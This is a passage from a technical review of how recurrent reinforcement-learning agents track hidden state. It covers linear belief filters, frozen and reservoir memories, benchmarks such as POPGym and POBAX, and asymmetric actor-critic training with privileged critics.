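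The selection was incomplete. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The bistable recurrent cell, a less common type of memory, never discarded the irrelevant information in the T-maze and failed to learn the task when there were four such variables. So the evidence supports a modified form of the view, in which most networks trained on reward learn to track the part of the belief that matters for reward.

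### When the belief update is linear

The Bayes update multiplies, adds and divides, so it is surprising that linear recurrent memories, which can only scale and add, do so well under partial observability. Zhao and colleagues explain part of this by working with logarithms. Take an environment where actions do not affect the transitions, and write T(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. The denominator in the Bayes update is the same for every state, so one can leave it out and restore it at the end. If w(s) is the logarithm of the resulting unnormalised belief, the update becomes

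w′(s′) = ln O(s′, o) + ln Σₛ T(s, s′) exp(w(s))

The first term depends only on the new observation, so ordinary layers can compute it before it enters the memory. The second term is the obstacle, because the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the w(s).

Now suppose that each latent state always moves to one particular next state, and that no two states move to the same one. The transition is then a permutation. Each s′ has exactly one predecessor, p(s′), so the sum has only one term that is not zero, and the logarithm cancels the exponential:

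w′(s′) = w(p(s′)) + ln O(s′, o)

This update is linear in w. It moves each entry to a new position and adds a number that depends on the observation. For example, if a train on a circular line advances one station per step, the score for station 5 moves to station 6, and the latest observation raises or lowers it. A later layer recovers the exact belief by taking the exponential of each entry and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The counter in the two-state example is the simplest case, where the state never changes.

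Zhao and colleagues extend the result to deterministic environments in which several states can lead to the same next state. After enough steps, only states that lie on cycles remain possible, and the transition permutes those states. The memory then needs the last few observations and the time step as inputs. When actions affect the transitions, the memory must apply a different permutation for each action. The LRU described earlier multiplies its memory by the same numbers at every step, so the theorem for environments with actions does not cover it.

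### A leaky filter for a world that sometimes flips

Few environments are perfectly deterministic. Suppose the latent state follows a permutation except for rare surprises, whose probability is proportional to a small number ε. Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to make the memory leak:

w′(s′) = (1 − δ) w(p(s′)) + δ ln O(s′, o)

A larger δ makes the filter forget faster. The update is still linear, and the filter's guess is the state with the highest score.

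Take the 85% sensor, and suppose the latent state flips with probability 0.01 before each reading. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Divided by 1.73, it becomes a single number x with the update

x′ = (1 − δ)x + δr

where r is +1 for an "A" reading and −1 for a "B". The filter guesses A when x is positive. This is essentially Eberhard and colleagues' memory trace, with λ = 1 − δ.

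A plain counter, which never discounts old readings, does badly here. After 200 steps in state A, its count favours A by about 140, so after a flip it takes roughly another 200 steps to switch to B. With δ = 1, the filter uses only the latest reading and is wrong 15% of the time. With δ = 0.1, a direct estimate gives an error of about 6%, nearly all of it in the six or seven readings after a flip. With δ = 0.2, the filter usually responds to a flip after about three readings, but short runs of misleading readings sometimes make it switch wrongly, and the total error is about 4%. The exact Bayes update is only slightly quicker. After a long run of "A" readings, it needs three "B" readings in a row to favour B, while the leaky filter with δ = 0.2 needs four.

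Zhao and colleagues prove that if δ equals a small enough constant divided by ln(1/ε), the filter's long-run error is at most proportional to ε log(1/ε) when ε is small. Intuitively, surprises happen on only a fraction of steps proportional to ε, so a good filter should not accept one until the evidence outweighs odds of roughly 1/ε against it. Each reading adds a fixed amount to the log-odds on average, so the filter needs a number of readings proportional to log(1/ε) and is wrong until then. With natural logarithms, ε log(1/ε) is about 0.046 for ε = 0.01 and 0.0069 for ε = 0.001.

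The exact Bayes filter has an error of the same order as the linear memory's, so when surprises are rare, the linear memory's error is larger by at most a constant factor. The proof assumes that every observation is possible in every recurring state and that the agent can tell the states apart by watching them through a full cycle.

This guarantee covers only guessing the most probable state, which requires less information than the full belief. With δ = 0.2, converting the filter's scores into probabilities never gives more than 0.85 for A, while the true belief can exceed 0.99. An agent deciding whether to risk a penalty of −100 needs to know when the probability is that high. Later layers can learn to commit when x passes some threshold, but x is not an exact function of the belief, so some decisions will be worse than they would be with the true belief.

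The theorems also show only what a memory can represent. Zhao and colleagues set the filter's parameters by hand from a known model, and the proofs don't show that gradient descent would find them. Their experiment suggests that it may not. An agent moves around a ring of 12 positions, sometimes slipping or overshooting, and sees only which of four beacons appears strongest. PPO agents with the hand-built leaky filter quickly learned a strong policy. Agents with a trained linear memory did worse, even when it held 256 numbers and the hand-built filter held 12. Agents with a trainable version of the leaky filter also did worse. That version has the same form as the hand-built filter, so it most likely did worse because of training.

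In the same experiment, agents that received the exact log-belief learned slowly and unreliably, because its entries became more and more negative. Agents that received the same information as ordinary probabilities got the best returns. So a memory can contain the whole belief and still be hard to learn from.

The theory is of little use for moderately random environments. In the two-state example, if the state flips with probability one half, remembering past readings doesn't help. If flips are less likely than that but not rare, old evidence still matters, but the exact update is far from linear.

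### Hidden tasks and learning to learn

The latent state can be the identity of the task, as well as a place or an object. Suppose each episode gives an agent two slot machines with new, unknown chances of paying out. Those chances stay fixed for the episode, and the agent can learn about them only by playing. If all chances are equally likely at first, the belief about each machine depends only on how many wins and losses it has produced. After three wins and one loss, the expected chance of winning is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

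Engineers can train a recurrent agent on many such episodes and then freeze its weights. In a new episode, the agent still tries both machines and comes to prefer the better one, because its hidden state accumulates evidence. Training on many related tasks like this is called meta-reinforcement learning. The slow algorithm that adjusts the weights produces a fast one that runs in the hidden state. In POMDP terms, the fast learning is inference about a latent state.

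AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether this is surprising. Some saw it as a sign that training tends to create new optimisers inside networks, perhaps with goals of their own. Others replied that it follows from elementary theory. When the better machine changes from episode to episode, every good policy has to use past rewards, so any training method that finds a good policy will find one that adapts.

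The second position is right about behaviour. Adaptation alone reveals little about the process inside the network. A rule that usually picks whichever machine has paid best in the last ten plays also adapts, without computing probabilities or searching through plans. Finding out whether a network does anything more sophisticated requires looking inside it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction and slot-machine tasks. They found that the trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other. They also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of this training, meaning that training would leave it unchanged, though this does not guarantee that training reaches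 one.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the simulation test to a wider range of tasks. They point out that the match in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments was incomplete, because the trained agents' internal states were not equivalent to the compact Bayes-optimal ones. The test uses two small neural networks as translators. One converts the agent's internal state into the belief, and the other does the reverse. Kuo and colleagues measured how accurate each translation was and how much reward the agent lost when it acted on the translated state.

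A translation from the hidden state to the belief works whenever the hidden state contains enough information to determine the belief, even if it also contains a lot of other information. Kuo and colleagues found that this translation worked well even for the recurrent layers of untrained networks, which can retain a jumbled record of the history. A translation from the belief to the hidden state fails if the network has different hidden states for histories with the same belief. With the 85% sensor, for example, "A" then "B" gives the same belief as "B" then "A", but a network may still store the order.

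In the slot-machine tasks, agents trained on reward alone earned close to the best possible return, but the translation from the belief to their recurrent layer was poor, so they had not learned the compact summary that the belief provides. Mutual information would not reveal this, because it does not fall when a hidden state contains other information besides the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues' results on irrelevant variables and random behaviour are therefore better evidence of learning than the raw number of bits.

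### Generalisation as hidden uncertainty

Beliefs about the task may matter even when the agent appears to see everything. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) considers a game in which an agent guesses an image's label until it is right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. The image determines the label, so this is an ordinary MDP, and the best policy on the training images always gives each image its correct label. On a new image, such a policy can repeat the same wrong guess for the whole episode.

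Suppose the training images leave a 70% chance that a new picture shows a T-shirt and a 30% chance that it shows a coat. If the agent has 20 guesses and loses 1 point for each wrong one, always guessing "T-shirt" loses 6 points on average. Guessing "T-shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" loses 0.3 points on average. The second policy uses memory, which would be useless if the agent already knew every label.

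Ghosh describes generalisation from limited training data as a POMDP in which the latent state is the true environment. Many environments are consistent with a finite set of training examples, and the agent does not know which one it is in. Given this uncertainty, the policy that generalises best on average is the one with the highest expected return in the "epistemic POMDP". It may therefore need memory, actions that gather information, or random choices, even when each environment is fully observable.

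The account also helps to explain why belief tracking might not develop. An ordinary algorithm trains on known environments, and once the agent has learned them, it is no longer uncertain about which one it is in, so keeping a belief about this earns it no extra reward. Ghosh and coworkers' algorithm, LEEP, approximates the uncertainty by resampling the training data, and it generalised better than PPO on four games from the Procgen benchmark. By the same reasoning, a recurrent agent should learn to handle uncertainty about things that vary during its training, but may have no useful belief about other things.

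### The value gradient as a rival to the belief

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* proposes that the hidden state tracks a value gradient, which is a smaller target than a belief. The proposal comes from control theory, where the aim is usually to minimise a cost. Let x be the latent state of a physical system and V(x) the lowest expected future cost starting from x. The gradient ∇V(x) gives the rate at which that cost would rise if the state shifted slightly in each direction. Control theorists call this gradient the co-state along an optimal path.

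In many physical systems, the best action depends on the future only through this gradient. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, and the action itself costs ½uᵀRu. The part of the total cost that the agent can influence at that moment is

½uᵀRu + uᵀg(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x). An agent that tracked the gradient ∇V(x) and could read g(x) from its current observation would not need a full belief.

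The clearest case under partial observability is a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Its Bayes filter is the Kalman filter, which keeps a best estimate x̂ of the state x and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The gradient of the optimal future cost at the true state is Px, where P is a fixed matrix that depends on the dynamics and the costs. The network's hidden state can then be h = Px̂. For example, if the system is one-dimensional, its velocity is the action u, and the running cost is ½(4x² + u²), then P = 2. If x̂ = 3, the hidden state is 6 and the best action is −6.

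In this case the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because if P is invertible, anyone who knows P can recover x̂ from h. The paper calls the two readings "nested rather than opposed", because the gradient is the part of the belief needed to choose the action. The accounts differ when some part of the latent state has no effect on future cost. The gradient is zero in that direction, so the hidden state can leave that part out, as most of Lambrechts and colleagues' networks did with irrelevant variables.

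The value-gradient account works less well when an agent has to act differently because it is unsure. In linear systems with quadratic costs, the best action does not depend on how uncertain the estimate is, so the agent loses nothing by storing only Px̂. In the two-state example, the whole problem is deciding when the belief is strong enough to commit, and the latent state takes only two values, so V has no gradient with respect to it. The account is therefore more plausible for a running robot than for an agent that must decide whether to gather more information.

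In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven test the idea on a simulated oscillating system, originally a model of a nerve cell, which the agent must bring to rest from partial observations of its voltage. They computed 500 optimal trajectories and their true gradients, then fitted linear probes to predict the gradient from each network's hidden state. The latent state itself predicts the gradient fairly well (R² = 0.87, where 1 is perfect), so a probe can partly succeed just because the network tracks that state. Only a score above 0.87 suggests that the network has computed something closer to the gradient.

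| Memory | R² for the latent state, reward only | R² for the gradient compared with the ceiling, reward only | The same, with the gradient as an extra target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| GRU | 0.93 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| minGRU | 0.96 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| minLSTM | 0.95 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| LRU | 0.95 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| S6 | 0.96 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6, a linear recurrent memory whose settings depend on the current input, was clearly above the ceiling. The other five tracked the latent state reasonably well but showed no clear sign of computing the gradient. This supports the belief view more than its rival, although one small system is not much evidence for either.

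In a further experiment, Leeftink and colleagues trained the policy to earn reward and also trained its hidden state to match the gradient of the critic's estimate. This raised every memory except the LRU clearly above the ceiling. It also improved the average return of the GRU, LSTM and S6 agents on two simulated humanoid robots, though S6 gained only slightly. The gains show that training on reward alone had left the memories room to improve. However, in the oscillating system the extra target also made nearly all the networks track the latent state better, so it is unclear which kind of information helped.

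### Prediction as a teacher

Reward may train memory poorly because it arrives rarely and depends on much besides the memory. In the two-state example, every reading gives a reward of −1 whatever the latent state is, so the agent's reward does not depend on the state until it commits. Predicting the next observation gives the network a training signal at every step. After one "A" reading, the next reading is "A" with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. After an "A" and a "B", the probability is 0.5. A network that predicts these probabilities correctly has to keep track of the lead, and it can learn to do so without ever committing.

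In principle, prediction can replace the belief. If a summary of the history gives the correct probability of every future series of observations, for every series of actions, it contains everything in the belief that could affect an observation. Such a summary is called a predictive state representation. If the observations include the rewards, it is enough for acting well.

Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, tested how far this goes by training the memory and the policy separately. They alternated between training the memory only to predict future observations and freezing it while PPO trained a policy on top, so the policy's gradient never reached the memory. Most experiments used transformers, and some used GRUs.

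In one task, RepeatPrevious, the agent must name the suit of the card it saw k steps earlier. For k as large as 64, transformers learned to predict whether a randomly chosen answer would be correct, while GRUs did poorly when k exceeded about 10. Across several types of memory, better prediction correlated with higher return. A transformer trained end to end from scratch learned much more slowly, because its policy could not improve until its memory worked, and the experience it gathered in the meantime was largely wasted.

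On four simulated robots with hidden velocities and noisy sensors, the separated method beat end-to-end training when both used 30 episodes per update. With 200 episodes per update, end-to-end training came close but learned more slowly. This fits the idea that reward trains the memory, but through a signal whose noise takes a lot of data to average out.

A good memory was not enough for a high return in harder games. In Minesweeper, Kwon and colleagues trained a memory on data from a strong hand-written policy, froze the memory, and trained a new policy from scratch with PPO. Every agent had the same memory, but the final return depended heavily on the number of episodes per update. So a poor return does not prove that an agent's memory is poor.

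Kwon and colleagues included rewards in the observations that the memory had to predict, and in RepeatPrevious the reward shows whether an answer was right. Their memory therefore learned from reward, but by predicting it rather than maximising it. They also changed how the game Concentration presents its observations, so their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

Kuo and colleagues found a similar advantage in small tasks where they knew the exact belief. They compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the best possible return in the slot-machine tasks and in easier versions of the two-door tiger problem, but the predictive agents' internal states matched the belief more closely. In the hardest version, where the tiger moves and listening is less reliable, only the predictive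 agents came close to the best return.

The clearest difference was in a task with 11 slot machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount indicates which machine pays 5, so the best plan is to play the eleventh once and then switch to that machine. Agents trained on reward alone learned to play the eleventh machine but did not consistently use the information, while the predictive agents learned to do both.

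A better match to the belief also went with better generalisation. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger moves and listening is right 70% of the time, then tested them with listening that was right 80% of the time. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average and the others −25.6. On these tasks, reward was a weaker training signal than prediction, and letting the policy's gradient train the predictive memory as well did not measurably improve the match to the belief.

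Prediction has the opposite weakness to reward, because it can train a network to remember details the task doesn't require. A memory trained to predict every observation would have to track the drifting variables that Lambrechts and colleagues' networks learned to discard, and in a task with detailed images these could take up most of its capacity. Prediction also does little to train memory when observations reveal little. In the combination lock, every observation is the same and the final reward is almost always zero, so a network could predict almost perfectly while remembering nothing.

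## The view that learned memory does less than it seems

Kuo and colleagues recovered the belief from untrained recurrent layers. This supports the view that learned memory does less for recurrent agents than it seems. If a random network already keeps a usable record of the past, training may add little to the agents' memory. Memory may also contribute little to their success if the tasks they succeed at don't require much of it.

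### Freezing the memory

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested the claim about training directly. They gave agents recurrent units with random weights, froze those weights, and trained only the layers around them. One trained layer prepares the input, a trained "mixer" after each recurrent unit recombines its outputs, and a small trained network, the readout, turns the result into actions. Most of the agents have two recurrent units. In the POPGym experiments, freezing left about 39% of the parameters trainable in the LRU agent and 30% in the GRU agent.

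| Test | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, average of 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots, average of 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Pixel games, average of 4 | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Longest delay with perfect recall, in steps | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |

The 18 settings are six tasks from POPGym, a collection of small memory tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The robot tasks hide either positions or velocities. In the delay test, the agent sees a one-bit cue, then a series of zeros, and must then report the cue. The frozen GRU reached 88.7% of the trained GRU's score on POPGym, 92% on the robots and 95% on the pixel games. The frozen LRU reached 95% of the trained LRU's score on the robots and outscored it on POPGym and the pixel games.

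The near tie between the frozen and trained LRUs on POPGym is less informative than it looks. In six of the 18 settings, none of the four recurrent agents beat a memoryless network by more than 0.1, so those settings are a poor test of memory. The frozen LRU's small lead also depends on one setting, where it scored −0.18 (standard deviation 0.38) and the trained LRU scored −0.50. Without that setting, the trained LRU would be slightly ahead. But the memoryless network averaged about zero over the 18 settings, so a frozen memory still provides most of the benefit of a trained one on these tasks.

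Average scores also don't show how the frozen agents fail. On the task of swinging a ball into a cup with only velocities visible, the frozen GRU averaged 677 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 467, while the trained GRU averaged 970. The frozen GRU's figures are consistent with seven runs that scored about 970 and three that scored about zero. It therefore seems to have had enough memory for the task but to have learned less reliably.

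The frozen and trained agents also had different learning rates on POPGym and the pixel games. In the pixel games, the frozen agents started with a rate six times that of the trained agents. This is reasonable if each rate suits its kind of agent, but it means freezing was not the only difference between them.

Sometimes training made the memory much worse. Wang, He and Jin also tested ParalESN, a linear memory designed for use without training. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task, it scored 0.98 when frozen and 0.19 when trained. Training could have left the starting weights unchanged, so the lower score shows that training went wrong and doesn't rule out better weights. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that their trainable leaky filter did worse than the one they had set by hand.

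### Why a random network can remember

Using a random recurrent network as a memory is an old idea called reservoir computing. Engineers leave the network, or reservoir, as it is and train only a readout. This can work because a readout does not need the memory to store the past in any particular format. Suppose a linear memory has two entries, with λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and starts at zero. After inputs x₁ and x₂, the entries contain

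x₂ + 0.9x₁ and x₂ + 0.5x₁

Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.4x₁, so a readout can recover the earlier input by dividing the difference by 0.4. The values 0.9 and 0.5 don't have to be chosen for this purpose, since almost any two different values would work. Longer histories need more entries, and recovering old inputs becomes more sensitive to noise.

The classical theory requires the echo state property. A network has this property if two copies that start with different hidden states always converge when given the same inputs, much as beliefs do under filter stability. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) shows that the network then defines a single fixed function from input histories to outputs, so a readout always receives the same response to the same history.

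An LRU has the echo state property whenever every λ is less than 1 in size, because each step multiplies the difference between the two copies by λ. A GRU may not have it, as Wang, He and Jin show by constructing one with two entries. One entry averages recent inputs, and the effect of its starting value gradually fades. The other is unaffected by the inputs and stays at its starting value, which can be either 0 or about 0.96. If the two copies start with different values of this second entry, they never converge, but this does not harm a readout that uses only the averaging entry.

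*Reservoir Computing Generalized* (Kubota, Imai and colleagues, 2024) turns this into the general principle that only the output has to become independent of the starting state. In one of its examples, the hidden state is a point (X, Y) moving around a circle. The inputs determine the radius r, while the angle depends on the starting state and the time. No weighted sum of X and Y removes the angle, but X² + Y² = r² does. A non-linear readout can learn transformations of this kind. Kubota and colleagues trained such readouts to recover past inputs from two simulated chaotic systems and a real magnetic oscillator. Total recall was short, equivalent to about one past input for each chaotic system and four for the oscillator.

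This theory explains less about the frozen agents than one might expect. Wang, He and Jin reset the hidden state at the start of every episode, so differences in starting state never affect their readouts. The agents need different histories to produce different hidden states. The echo state property does not guarantee this, since a network that forgot every input immediately would also have the property.

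In a linear memory, forgetting the starting state conflicts with remembering a cue, because both fade by the same factor λ at each step. An entry keeps a tenth of a cue after 256 steps if λ is about 0.991, but needs a λ of about 0.9955 to keep as much after 512 steps. Training can move λ closer to 1, while a frozen LRU keeps its initial values. This may be why the trained LRU recalled the cue over a delay twice as long.

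Random memory could make Baisero's task with the priest easier, which is hard because the agent must learn the detour and how to use memory at the same time. If a random network retains the priest's answer for long enough, the agent still has to discover the detour and learn to use the answer, but it doesn't have to learn to store it. The training signal for the readout also doesn't have to pass back through every step since the answer. Something similar may have helped OpenAI Five, given its short training windows.

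### Tasks that need little memory

The other claim behind this view is that agents can pass many tests of memory without remembering much. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) introduced 15 partially observable tasks, including card games, mazes and balancing problems, and trained 13 kinds of network on them with PPO. They scored each run by the highest average reward it reached during training, on a scale from −1 to 1.

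The GRU had the best overall score, 0.349. A network given the last four observations (frame stacking) scored 0.190, and a memoryless one scored 0.067. Frame stacking did worse than recurrence across the whole benchmark but was nearly as good on some kinds of task.

| Task | No memory | Last four observations | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole without seeing positions, hard | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
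| Swing up a pendulum without seeing its angle, hard | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Repeat a recent observation, easy | −0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat an older observation, medium | −0.49 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Repeat the first observation of the episode, medium | −0.39 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Escape from a maze, easy | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Four observations were almost enough for the pole task, even though it seems to need a long memory and Morad and colleagues write that the agent must add up velocities over time. This is probably because gravity accelerates a pole more the further it leans, so the agent can estimate the angle from how the velocity changed over the last few steps, without adding anything up. The pendulum works in a similar way. These tasks fit the view that recent history nearly determines the latent state in many problems. Frame stacking fails when the important observation is older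 than the window, as in a long T-maze.

Mazes are a poor test of memory for a different reason. The memoryless network scored highest on almost all the maze tasks. On the hardest exploration maze it scored 0.858, while the LSTM scored −0.206. Morad and colleagues suggest that memoryless agents learn to follow walls, which takes them through all of a simple maze. In mazes with loops, an agent that follows walls can circle forever, but a little randomness in its actions breaks the cycle. A new memory design that does well on mazes may therefore owe its success to something other than memory, such as having more parameters.

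Surprisingly, a memoryless network that also received the current time step as input had the highest average score of all 13 networks on the easy version of Battleship, where firing twice at the same square reduces the reward. An agent given the time step can fire at squares in a fixed order, which avoids repeats without any memory of earlier shots.

### Checking whether memory helps

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose a way to screen out poor tests of memory. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent given more information about the latent state does better than one given less, with the algorithm and network kept as similar as possible. If the extra information doesn't help, a memory that recovers it is unlikely to help either, and any improvement after adding memory probably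 has another cause.

The game Battleship shows how to choose the agents for this comparison. One agent sees only whether its last shot hit. Another sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could provide. A third sees the grid and the enemy's ships. A good memory should raise the first agent's score to that of the agent with the grid. No memory can raise it to the score of the agent that sees the ships, because the history does not determine where the ships are.

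The familiar robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities often fail this test. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial information usually did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state, for example on a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities. The memoryless agents already had the missing information, so the recurrent network must have helped in some way other than recovering it, perhaps by making the policy easier to learn. Researchers have used these tasks in many comparisons of memory, including those by Ni and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, so some of the differences they found may not reflect memory.

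Tao and colleagues collected tasks that pass into a benchmark called POBAX:

- a T-maze
- two sizes of RockSample, where the agent must use an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting
- Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid
- a walking robot and a running robot with only velocities visible
- two mazes that show only the area just in front of the agent
- two simulated robots that the agent sees as single images
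- a survival game called Crafter, with the agent's inventory hidden

Three kinds of memory agent, two recurrent and one transformer, were trained on these tasks with 30 seeds each. All three did better than the agent given only the current observation and worse than the agent given more information.

Passing also depends on the training setup. Tao and colleagues found that performance changed with the network's width and the number of environment copies run in parallel, so they recommend settings for each task. They left out a third maze because it was too hard for the agents to explore.

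A performance gap alone also does not show that memory would help. In the combination lock, for example, seeing the latent state would help a great deal, but memory would not. The results for the three memory agents are therefore essential to the evidence for POBAX.

Using memory can have a cost as well, so comparing final scores can underestimate how well a memory works. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built the pixel games used in the frozen-memory experiments. Each game has a fully observable version and a partially observable one. This allows two measurements:

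observability gap = score with memory when fully observable − score with memory when partially observable

memory bias = score with memory when fully observable − score without memory when fully observable

The memory bias was negative for every design tested, so adding memory lowered scores when the agent could already see everything. Two of the designs, a gated delta network and a minGRU, had almost the same average score on the partially observable games, 0.469 and 0.471. The gated delta network's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, but its memory bias was 0.091 more negative. It was apparently better at recovering hidden information but harder to train, and the two effects cancelled out.

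POBAX and these paired games are good tests of whether memory helps, but not of whether it has to be learned. A T-maze passes the POBAX test, but the agent only has to remember one bit, which a frozen LRU can hold for 256 steps. Training agents with frozen memory on all of the POBAX tasks would connect the two deflationary claims.

### Storing, selecting and counting

Holding a cue while nothing else happens is an easy form of memory. Repeating an episode's first observation is harder, because the agent keeps receiving new values that look like the one it has to remember. On the medium version of this task, Wang, He and Jin's trained GRU scored 0.66, the frozen GRU 0.40 and the trained LRU −0.50. The standard deviations for the two GRUs were 0.36 and 0.59, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The gap between the GRUs and the LRU is larger, and fits the idea that gates help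 protect old information from new inputs.

An agent with frozen memory can still learn to select some of what it stores. The layer before the first recurrent unit learns, so training can change what reaches that unit. In agents with two units, training can also change what reaches the second, because its input comes from a trained mixer after the first. In the pixel games, gradients passed back through the frozen memory trained a whole visual system.

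When Wang, He and Jin froze the mixers as well, the average POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. These scores are still far above the memoryless network's, so a random memory with a trained readout is enough for much of the benchmark. The drop shows that the layers around the memory matter, but it doesn't separate the benefit of selecting what to store from the benefit of interpreting it.

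Counting is a more serious challenge. Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2023), in *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents*, studied tasks where agents accumulate evidence. Wang, He and Jin report that frozen GRUs and simpler frozen networks failed all three of that study's tasks, two of which required counting.

Reservoir theory may explain this. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025), a review, describes results showing that echo state networks can approximate a broad class of fading-memory functions, whose outputs depend less and less on older inputs. A count depends on the first item as much as the last, so the optimal counter in the two-state example is outside this class. A linear memory with λ = 0.999 would still come close over short periods, since an item from 100 steps ago would keep about 90% of its original weight.

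*Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (2022) makes a similar distinction for a set of 20 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. A frozen pool of units that only held their inputs was enough to solve them. The paper attributes this to the tasks, which require a network to hold information but not to add it up over time or generate a sequence from it.

Results from the newer frozen agents do not show whether counting needs a trained memory. In the pixel version of a counting game, the frozen LRU scored 0.30 and the trained LRU 0.27, while the frozen GRU scored 0.26 and the trained GRU 0.31. All four scores are low, so none of the agents learned to count well. Wang, He and Jin left the original POPGym version of this game out of their 18 settings because of bugs in the software. They also left out a card-matching game, a task that requires repeating a whole sequence of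 cards, and a slot-machine task. Their average therefore omits several tasks that require more than holding one fact or estimating a quantity from recent observations.

The evidence that frozen memory works also comes from fairly small tasks. Training OpenAI Five with its LSTM frozen would be a much harder test of the view that learned memory does less than it seems.

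## The view that extra information during training does much of the work

Recurrent agents may also owe part of their success to information they receive only in training. Most of them learn in a simulator, which must track the latent state to run. Engineers can use this privileged information to guide training, as long as the finished policy works without it. AlphaStar's critic, for example, received information from the opponent's side of the game. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) cites several other recent successes that relied on a privileged critic, including systems that control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, race drones, and drive in the video game Gran Turismo.

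If this view is right, many successful agents trained on an easier learning problem than the one in the hardness theorems. In the combination lock, for example, an agent that sees the latent state during training finds the right actions in a few dozen episodes instead of hundreds of millions, and the same actions then open the lock for an agent that sees nothing.

### A critic that sees the latent state

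In asymmetric actor-critic training, the policy acts on the history through its hidden state. The simulator also gives the critic the latent state, which the critic uses to estimate future reward. The rest of the training loop is unchanged. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so it doesn't need the latent state.

Early asymmetric actor-critic methods gave the critic only the latent state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that this is unsound when the policy has a memory. Future reward depends on the agent's future actions, which depend on its history, and the latent state does not contain that history.

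In the task with the priest, suppose the good exit is worth 1 and the bad exit −1. At the fork between the exits, an agent that has asked the priest will earn 1, while one that hasn't must guess and will earn 0 on average. The latent state (the agent's position and the location of the good exit) is the same in both cases. If half of the agents at the fork have asked, the best estimate of the reward from the latent state alone is 0.5 for all of them. Asking the priest therefore doesn't change the estimate, so an algorithm that relies on it gives the detour no credit.

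The estimate V(s) generally has no single correct value. It should average over all the histories that could have led to s, but their probabilities depend on how much time has passed, and the latent state need not include the time. Baisero and Amato also prove that V(s) is generally biased even when it is well defined. Suppose a half-trained agent in the two-state example takes another reading after "A" then "B", but commits after "B" then "A". Both histories give a belief of 0.5, so averaging V(s) over the belief gives the same number for both. But committing at even odds has an expected reward of −45, while a reading has a reward of −1, so the agent's expected return differs between the two histories and the average must be wrong for at least one of them.

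Their remedy is to give the critic both the history h and the latent state s. The new estimates average out to the right value for each history:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

For example, after one "A" reading, committing to A earns 10 if the state is A and −100 if it is B. A critic that sees the state outputs 10 in 85% of these cases and −100 in the other 15%. The average is −6.5, the expected reward given only the history. The change to the policy that makes an action more likely depends only on the history and the action, so using the critic's correct values for each state instead of their average leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

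Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks where agents must gather and remember information, with 20 runs for each method.

| Task | History only | Latent state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest task, two sizes | failed | failed | learned |
| Car-Flag | failed | learned | learned |
| Shopping, two sizes | learned | learned slowly, poor final policy | learned best |
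| Cleaner | learned | learned, then collapsed | learned |
| Memory-Four-Rooms, two sizes | learned | failed | learned |

The critic with both inputs was the only one that worked on every task. At the fork in the priest task, it estimated higher values for agents that had already asked the priest, so the policy's training signal reflected the value of the detour.

The bias matters less when the latent state contains most of the information in the history. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to use its camera to catch another drone. In an open arena, a critic given only the latent state did about as well as an unbiased one. When a wall could hide the other drone, the unbiased critic did slightly better. Their unbiased critic takes the policy's hidden state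 as an input instead of processing the history with a second recurrent network. This is enough because the policy's actions depend on the history only through that hidden state.

### Why the latent state helps

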